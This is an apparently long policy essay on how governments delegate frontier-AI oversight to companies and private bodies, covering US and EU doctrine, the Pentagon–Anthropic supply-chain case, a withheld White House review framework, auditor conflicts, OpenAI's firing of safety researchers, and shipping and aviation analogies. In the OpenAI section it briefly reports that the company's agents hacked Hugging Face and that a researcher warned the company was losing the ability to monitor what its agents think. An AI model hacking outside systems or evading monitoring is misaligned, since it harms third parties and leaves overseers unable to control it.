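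Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the US government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The Congressional Research Service noted that their petitions were still pending in early September. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised another objection in an earlier round of the litigation. Its *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone with significant federal power is an "officer", whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint, even if the law calls their employer private. If the Court agreed, a company executive could not sit on a board with binding regulatory power unless the government had appointed them.

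### A board of developers

Suppose the five largest American developers set up a Release Board, choose its members, and ask Congress to let it set the conditions that every developer must meet before releasing a frontier model. Its legality would depend on what Congress wrote:

| What the law provides | Would it survive? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's conditions bind every developer as soon as the Board adopts them | Almost certainly not | *Carter Coal* |
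| The conditions take effect only if the Commerce Department approves them, and it can change them | Very probably | *Sunshine Anthracite*, *Consumers' Research* |
| The conditions take effect unless the department objects within 60 days | Uncertain, because silence may not count as approval | *Consumers' Research* |
| The department sets the conditions, but the Board can order a model offline before any official reviews the order | Depends on the court | *Alpine*, the horseracing cases |
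| The conditions bind only developers that join, and leaving has no legal consequence | The doctrine doesn't apply, though antitrust law may | None |

The first version has almost the same defect as the law struck down in *Carter Coal*, because a smaller developer would need permission from rivals that profit from its delay. The Amtrak litigation suggests that turning the Board into a federal corporation wouldn't fix this unless a disinterested official could overrule the Board.

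The power to take a model offline is the most legally doubtful part of the fourth version. A developer that wins on appeal can get a fine back, but it can't recover the business it lost to competitors during months offline. This makes such an order more like Alpine's expulsion than an ordinary penalty. The Board would probably lose in the Fifth Circuit, where SpaceX has its headquarters. Congress could solve the problem simply by requiring an official to sign each order. This need not cause much delay, since the Commerce Department took only hours to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026.

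Most tasks that governments might give developers are easier to defend than this. A developer that counts its own training compute, or opens its model to testers, gains no power over anyone else. A private laboratory that tested other companies' models for CAISI would have more influence, but its role would be lawful if CAISI decided what to do about the results. CAISI could also adopt the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, if it kept the right to change it.

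### Europe's stricter rule

The European Union's equivalent also began with heavy industry. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. The bodies calculated levies on steel companies, and Meroni, an Italian firm, refused to pay. The European Court of Justice ruled for Meroni in 1958.

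The *Meroni* doctrine limits what a European institution can delegate and determines how closely it must supervise. The institution can't delegate more power than it has, and the private body must give reasons and accept court review, as the institution must. The institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria, and not wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

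The High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval under the scrap scheme, but the Court held that this still left too much discretion with the Brussels bodies. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, a power to refuse approval was most of what the US government needed. The second version of the Release Board would very probably be lawful in the United States, but it would face some legal risk in Europe. Deciding when a model is too dangerous to release involves weighing safety against economic benefit, which is the kind of choice *Meroni* reserves for public institutions.

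The Court relaxed the doctrine somewhat in 2014, when it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in emergencies. Legislation had set precise conditions for the bans, and the regulator was a public agency. The Court pointed out that the bodies in *Meroni* were private, so the decision is weaker support for delegating powers to a board of companies.

The EU's AI Act seems to stay within these limits. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models, with comments from developers and others. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it in another way. The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate, and it alone can fine developers under these rules or order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

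### Why pledges escape both rules

Neither doctrine has much bearing on a pure pledge. When six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, each said only what it would do itself, and none received authority over a competitor, a customer or the public. The doctrines also have little bearing on substitution, because the government only declines to use its power, and no constitutional doctrine requires it to legislate.

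Suppose the Commerce Department wants every frontier developer to wait 30 days before releasing a model. To require this by regulation, it would need authority from Congress, and it would normally have to publish a draft, respond to comments and defend its reasons in court. It could skip these steps and still get most of the result by persuading the five largest developers to promise the same delay.

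Critics can fairly call that a way around public law. Defenders can answer that those procedures exist because a regulation binds people who never agreed to it, whereas a developer can refuse a pledge or abandon it later. Governments also need to be able to make informal requests. If every request needed a rulemaking, an official couldn't phone a company about a newly discovered flaw and suggest that it hold back a model for a week.

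This answer works for the company that signs, but less well for everyone else. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the White House's request, a security firm outside that group lost early access without having agreed to anything. If a regulation had excluded the firm, it could have challenged the government's reasons in court.

The excluded firm would have one promising argument, that the government was responsible for its exclusion. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a private decision counts as the government's if officials coerced it or encouraged it so strongly that they effectively made it. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, which would be good evidence of such control. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their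 posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove them. OpenAI could say that it would have started with a small group anyway.

Courts also occasionally treat an informal document as a rule. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit set aside guidance on air pollution permits because the Environmental Protection Agency was applying it as if it were binding. A court might likewise set aside a "voluntary" AI framework if officials punished developers for departing from it. The court would first need to see the framework, and the administration has kept secret the one it finished in August 2026.

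Pledges thus fall into a gap in public law. The gap is fairly harmless while companies can refuse, but it becomes more serious when officials make companies worse off for refusing.

### When a promise follows a threat

The leading case on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had a commission on youth morality that could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. In letters to a distributor, it listed books it considered objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the list, and the distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the letters.

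The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. According to the complaint, she told one insurer that she would go easier on its unrelated violations if it complied. The Court held that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten a company with government action to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

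This rule protects speech, so it doesn't prohibit all government pressure on developers. Officials plainly break it if they threaten a developer to make it delete a critical report. But a threat made to get 30 days of access to a model may not suppress any opinion, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is itself a form of speech. The developer might instead have to argue that officials lacked the power they were threatening to use, which was a large part of the objection to the June 2026 export order.

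### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested these limits, although here officials wanted a developer to drop its safeguards against certain uses. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its contractual restrictions but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

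According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum at a meeting on February 24, 2026. It had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

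Formal designations followed in early March under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by a vote of 2-1 |
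| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did they violate due process? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions because the statute it was applying required no bad motive, according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the model, whatever Anthropic intended.

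The conflict over retaliation is harder to reconcile. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's own words, including a Pentagon memorandum that said Anthropic's risk level had risen because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and given the company a top secret facility clearance. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, since one assumed that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

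Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the claim that contract negotiations can't involve protected speech, but decided the case as one of retaliation for what Anthropic had already said. Under *Vullo*'s test, the February ultimatum looks like coercion in almost every respect. Hegseth had power over the company, named the consequences and set a deadline. The remaining question is whether he wanted to silence Anthropic or just to change a contract. If he had only threatened to buy from someone else, that would have been ordinary bargaining, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own vendors. A ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic is much harder to explain as a purchasing decision.

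The government has a better case for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. A military customer has reason to worry about a product that might refuse an order in a crisis. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading, training that makes a model safer could help justify excluding its maker. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems more natural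 because the statute's list begins with sabotage.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

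For now, a developer that refuses a government's terms and publicly explains why has some protection against being punished for what it said, but much less against losing the government's business because it refused. A company that depends on federal contracts may therefore sign a pledge it would otherwise reject, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it signed willingly.

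## Who answers to the public for these arrangements?

Courts ask whether officials had the power to make an arrangement with a developer, but an arrangement can pass that test and still leave nobody answerable to the public for it. If a model does serious harm after a voluntary government review, the developer can say officials tested it, and officials can say they had no power to stop its release. Critics think this makes such arrangements illegitimate. They are largely right that a company shouldn't decide how much risk everyone else bears, but their argument is compatible with a larger role for private bodies than it first appears.

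### Can a promise take the place of a law?

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions that impose a serious risk on everyone need public authorization.
2. A company's promise doesn't have public authorization.
3. So a promise can't take the place of a law.

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher, defends a more general version in *The Privatized State* (2020), a book about governments that contract out prisons, welfare services and other public functions. A contract never settles everything, so the contractor has to decide, for example, whether a welfare applicant has tried hard enough to find work. Such decisions change what people are entitled to, and Cordelli, following Kant, argues that only someone acting in everyone's name may make them. On this view, a company that makes them imposes its will on another private party, which is wrong even if the company is competent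 and means well. A developer that decides how much cyberattack risk is acceptable is in a similar position, except that the people at risk may never have used its product.

It is more defensible to require that public authority set the limits within which companies take risks than to require public authorization for every risky decision. Carmakers put dangerous machines on the road without asking the public about each new model, but they do so within limits set by legislatures through safety standards and by courts through damages awards. US federal law sets very few such limits for frontier AI.

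Companies know far more than legislators about what their models can do, as defenders of pledges point out, but knowing the size of a risk doesn't settle whether other people should bear it. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Another month of work on safeguards would halve that chance and cost $300 million. On average the delay would save 50 lives, at $6 million each. US regulators commonly accept costs of around $13 million to prevent a death, so by their standard the developer should wait. But the developer would pay the $300 million, while the risk falls mostly on other people.

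If the developer had put the chance at 0.1%, the delay would save five lives at $60 million each, and the same standard would favor an immediate release. The developer's expertise therefore gives it control over the estimate that determines the decision. That control is a good reason for someone else to check the estimate, and it does little to justify letting the developer choose the standard too.

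The claim that promises lack public authorization is harder to defend when an elected official has approved them. President Trump signed the White House accord himself, and voters can judge his party for it. But his approval in September couldn't cover the content of the companies' minimum internal standards, which hadn't been written and aren't due until January. A minister who publishes a specific agreement and has to defend it in Parliament gives it considerably more authorization, even without a statute. The claim is therefore true of vague or secret promises, but much weaker for open and specific ones.

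Even if both premises hold, they only rule out replacing law with a promise. Private bodies could still work under a law. The legal scholar Jody Freeman, who doubts that any realm is purely public or private, thinks accountability can come from several imperfect sources at once, including contract terms, professional standards and outside monitoring. In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), she adds that governments can use contracts to bind private firms to public duties such as openness and fair procedures. CAISI could in principle have made publication of its test results a condition of its agreements, although it had little to offer a developer that refused.

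### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out a fuller scheme of private governance under public goals. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It then licenses private regulators, and every developer has to buy the services of one. These regulators write and enforce the detailed rules, and compete to find better ways of achieving the outcomes. The government checks their results and can withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients do badly.

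Under this arrangement, public authorities set the acceptable level of risk and private experts work out how to stay below it, which answers much of Cordelli's concern. Cordelli would probably still object that writing the detailed rules involves a lot of discretion.

A more practical problem is that the scheme needs outcomes a government can measure. Officials can count car crashes, but if ten AI developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the government would wait a century, on average, for the first one. It would then learn too late which private regulator had been lax. It would have to judge the regulators by their tests and procedures instead, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to get from them. Developers might also shop for the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on a government willing to revoke licenses.

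Recent proposals include parts of the idea. California Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

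The reporting duty is valuable because it would give a public body information that now stays inside companies. But the draft tightly limits what the government could do next. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Anthropic, which would have to obey the law, chose this high threshold.

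### A review framework that the public can't read

Government involvement doesn't guarantee public authorization. Officials finished the framework for reviewing covered frontier models by their August 1, 2026 deadline but have refused to publish it.

#### Who has seen it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which summarizes an Axios report. On August 4, Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Both reports could be right, since the three companies might have read a draft but not the final text.

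Officials briefed the industry at the White House later that day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but a person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The same person said the officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers. Officials from several parts of the administration will reportedly run the reviews, so even a member of Congress with a specific complaint might not know whom to summon.

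#### Why officials withheld it

In August a White House spokesperson said that the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on September 1.

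*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) includes the group's objections in its summary of the case. The group says the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. It also says the process has no legal authority of any kind. That probably goes too far, because a president needs little authority to invite companies into a voluntary program. The objection is much stronger if companies can't really refuse.

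On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for the defendants, withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them:

| Record | Pages | Reasons that officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged presidential or internal communications |
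| Draft of an executive order, dated May 24, which officials offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged presidential or internal communications, including legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies, from June 25 to September 17, about which "trusted partners" could use a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's strongest case for secrecy concerns the 28 messages. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would be useful to anyone who wanted to steal it, and officials say they took the names from customer lists received in confidence. The messages are also relevant to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, when it was unclear whether the company had only told officials who its partners were. If officials were writing to companies to identify cleared partners, they were probably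 doing more than receiving names.

The reasons for withholding the framework itself are weaker. The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was not classified in August. Officials may have classified it since, or the seven pages may include secret thresholds. But agencies normally have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and officials said they could not separate any of it.

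The privilege for internal deliberations doesn't usually cover a finished policy. The privilege for presidential communications can cover one, but both privileges fall under an exemption that protects documents within the government. Officials would weaken their claim if they had given the text to companies, so it matters legally whether the companies at the August meeting read the framework or only heard about it. A judge can settle much of this by reading the seven pages in private.

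The administration refused even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It does not appear to have published the framework since.

#### What the coalition asked for

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but insisted on seeing the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They argued that Congress needs this information too, because it can't sensibly write a law on frontier AI without knowing what the executive branch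 is already doing.

Officials could meet much of this modest request without helping an attacker. They could publish how long a review may last, who makes the decisions, whether a developer can appeal, and what happens to the results, while keeping the test questions and thresholds secret.

The coalition also worried that a framework shared only with the largest companies would entrench them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August preview. Nolan found disagreement about who benefits from excluding open-weight models. Developers of these models face fewer obstacles and might catch up with the leaders, but customers may prefer a closed model they think the government has approved.

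It is too early to tell which effect will be larger, but it is clearer that small companies have less information. Large developers have at least been briefed on what a review involves, while a small company that hopes to build a frontier model has to guess what security it will need.

### Who can be questioned when something goes wrong?

Suppose a developer submits a model for review, releases it on schedule, and two months later someone uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Several bodies could ask what happened:

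| Who asks | Who has to answer | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Officials, and company executives if a committee issues a subpoena | Testimony and records, although a member acting alone can usually only ask |
| CAISI | The developer, as far as its agreement provides | Test results and whatever else the developer agreed to share |
| State regulators | Large developers | Reports of critical safety incidents |
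| The developer's board committee | Managers | Reports from the internal team and the auditor |
| The auditor | Managers and staff | Whatever its contract lets it see |
| A court | Anyone the injured people can sue | Documents and sworn testimony, often years later |
| The press | Nobody | Published reports, interviews and leaks |

Board members and auditors probably know the most about these arrangements, but they answer to the company. Elected officials know much less. Members of Congress could demand the government's test results, but they would first need to know that a review had taken place, and CAISI no longer does much to inform them. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the office, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Congress began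 asking why in August.

CAISI also has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this would bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Either way, it is harder for an outsider to establish who decided to ignore a bad result when more officials are involved in a test.

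State law fills part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report them within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require independent audits from the same date. A state regulator could learn of the hospital attack within days, but it would have no power over the federal officials who had reviewed the model.

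#### How badly do voluntary commitments score?

Rost rated voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six tests drawn from political theory, the worst result among the six arrangements in the April 2026 study:

| Test | What it asks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those bound by decisions get reasons they could accept? | Failing |
| Accountability | Must someone explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences? | Failing |
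| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions? | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does the right level of government decide? | Strained |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing |

The low ratings are plausible, but the method gives them only weak support. Rost devised the framework and was the only one to apply it, and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of powerful models from that of weak institutions, as Rost admits.

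Rost's legitimacy test is about public reasons, but the explanation for the failing grade begins with the lack of democratic authorization, which is a different matter. A company could publish excellent reasons for a decision that nobody authorized it to make. Rost also treats the UK's AI Security Institute and the companies' commitments as separate cases, although the institute can test models only because companies let it. The institute's published evaluations count toward its "adequate" rating on accountability, while the companies are rated "failing" partly because nobody outside verifies what they report. Assessing the two together would probably raise the companies' accountability rating to "strained", but it would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

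The ratings also predate the White House accord, whose auditors and board committees might improve accountability, depending on how independent they turn out to be.

### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

Under the accord, each developer hires its own outside auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody says so.

Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer. After a mild report, the developer has an 80% chance of renewing the contract each year, so the firm can expect four more years of work, worth $20 million. A harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 40%. If the chance then returns to 80% for later years, the firm can expect only two more years, worth $10 million. Writing the harsh report therefore costs the firm $10 million in expected fees.

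Fear of exposure discourages the audit firm from glossing over problems, but if the chance of discovery is only 10%, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $100 million to outweigh the lost fees. If a public body chose the auditors and paid them from a levy on developers, a developer could no longer drop an auditor over the content of its report. The public body would then have to resist pressure from the industry.

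An evaluator who takes no fee still needs access from the developer, so money is only part of the difficulty. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a legal mandate for outside evaluations.

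METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It accepts no other compensation from them. The disclosure helps readers judge METR's reports but doesn't remove the incentive.

In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, for the first evaluation partnership that gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer. Accenture already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address this conflict of interest.

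Developers have a fair argument for choosing their evaluators. Few firms have the skills, and a developer needs to trust outsiders who will see its most valuable secrets. That supports letting a developer object to a particular auditor for good reason, or pick one from a public list, but it doesn't justify letting the developer also set the fee, the length of the audit and what the public gets to read. Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the government, which could help to exclude incompetent ones, but registration alone wouldn't remove their incentive to please the developers who hire them.

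### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on staff who know where to look. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about their contact with outside safety organizations. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked to see their personal phones in September and found that some had set their Signal chats to disappear. The company's research leaders said in a public statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three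 safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers believe the company used this as a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their letter, the researchers say he was careful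 to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Protecting model designs is a normal concern, and when Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in October, it told its employees not to discuss model architectures with them. Disappearing messages are consistent with both hiding a leak and ordinary caution. But OpenAI has never said publicly what information the three mishandled, and the researchers say it hasn't told them either.

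Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. An employee who doesn't know why the three were dismissed can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may decide to have none. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing individuals by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone outside management review any dismissal that involves such contact. The researchers feared that the company would use their case to pull back from METR. So far OpenAI has said it remains committed to outside assessors, and has announced a pilot in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

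The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and several oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, and the company's research leaders replied publicly. California's frontier AI law protects safety staff who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't list private evaluators, so an employee who takes the same warning to METR may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

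## What happened when other industries were given public tasks?

Other industries have taken on public tasks with mixed results. American nuclear plants became much more reliable while the industry inspected itself under a regulator that could shut down any plant. A chemical industry program without outside checks doesn't seem to have reduced pollution, although it may have prevented accidents. Boeing employees acted for the aviation regulator in approving a new aircraft model, and two planes of that model crashed.

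| Industry | What private bodies do | Form of delegation | Who keeps oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Inspect and certify ships | Implementation | The state whose flag the ship flies |
| Aircraft | Certify their own designs and finished aircraft | Implementation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Chemicals | Write a safety code and report on themselves | Private rule-making, partly as a substitute for law | Environmental regulators, but not over the code |
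| Nuclear power | Inspect one another's plants | Private rule-making | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Trade | Limit their own exports | Substitution | The governments that asked for the limits |

### Ships

A country that registers ships has a duty to other countries to keep those ships safe. The main treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), lets this "flag state" entrust inspections to organizations it recognizes. Most of these are classification societies, private bodies that began in the eighteenth century by telling insurers which ships were sound. They write technical rules for hulls and machinery and certify that ships meet them. They also issue, in the flag state's name, the safety certificates that SOLAS requires. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it.

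Under SOLAS, the flag state must "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the inspection, whoever carries it out. A classification society that finds a ship unfit must make sure the owner fixes it and inform the flag state. If the owner doesn't fix it, the ship should lose its certificate. This arrangement is probably the closest real match to the invented treaty between Astria and Belmar, in which each state owes a duty that private companies carry out.

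Shipowners choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, which creates the same conflict of interest as letting developers choose their AI auditors. An owner facing an expensive repair could look for a more lenient society, a practice known as class hopping. In the 1990s, the leading societies responded by agreeing to share a ship's records when it changed society and to insist that overdue repairs be made.

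The oil tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It flew the Maltese flag, and the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. A French court convicted RINA of pollution in 2008, along with the oil company Total and others, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The European Union also tightened its rules for classification societies, and the European Commission can now fine them or withdraw their recognition.

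RINA was also the defendant in *LG and Others v Rina SpA*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2020. The *Al Salam Boccaccio '98*, a Panamanian-flagged ferry, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives of the victims sued in Genoa, where RINA is based. RINA argued that it had certified the ferry on Panama's behalf and so shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts.

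The Court held that acting for a state, even for a public purpose, doesn't by itself give a private body immunity. The body must be using public powers, meaning powers that ordinary private parties don't have. RINA had apparently only checked the ship against fixed requirements, under a commercial contract with the owner, while Panama kept the right to choose and interpret them. The law, not RINA, barred a ship without a certificate from sailing. The Court left it to the Italian judges to verify these facts and didn't decide whether RINA had been negligent.

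The ruling concerns who can be sued, which is separate from attribution, so it doesn't relieve Panama of its duties to other states. But in practice, the victims of both disasters pursued the society rather than the flag state. Such claims don't always succeed. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping for the damage from the tanker *Prestige*, which sank off Galicia in 2002, and lost in a US appeals court ten years later because it couldn't show that the bureau had been reckless.

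It's hard to say how much classification societies contribute to safety. The world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and now loses a few dozen, but navigation, ship design and weather forecasts have also improved. Port authorities provide a check on the societies' work. They board foreign ships, detain unsafe ones, and publish the results by flag state and by society. An owner who finds a lenient society may therefore still have a ship detained for weeks in a European port.

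AI has no equivalent of that second inspection. A foreign government whose citizens use a hosted model can test its answers but can't inspect the data center. The rules for AI are also much less settled. A surveyor can measure the thickness of a steel plate and compare it with a table, whereas an evaluator has to judge whether a model that failed a test might pass it with a better prompt. If an evaluator had wide discretion to decide whether a model may be released, it would have a better claim than RINA did to be using public powers, and so perhaps a better claim to immunity.

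### Aircraft

American aviation regulators have relied on private individuals to examine aircraft since the 1920s. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, traces how this practice grew into the current program, Organization Designation Authorization, which the FAA established in 2005. The FAA authorizes a company to do certification work, and employees in a special unit of the company act for the FAA. By law, they are independent of their employer when they do so. The FAA can withdraw the authority at any time and can change or reverse the unit's decisions.

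This easily meets the legal test that an official must have the last word, and it saves the government a great deal of money. In 2021 the FAA had about 1,350 certification staff for some 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40.

#### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The software relied on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

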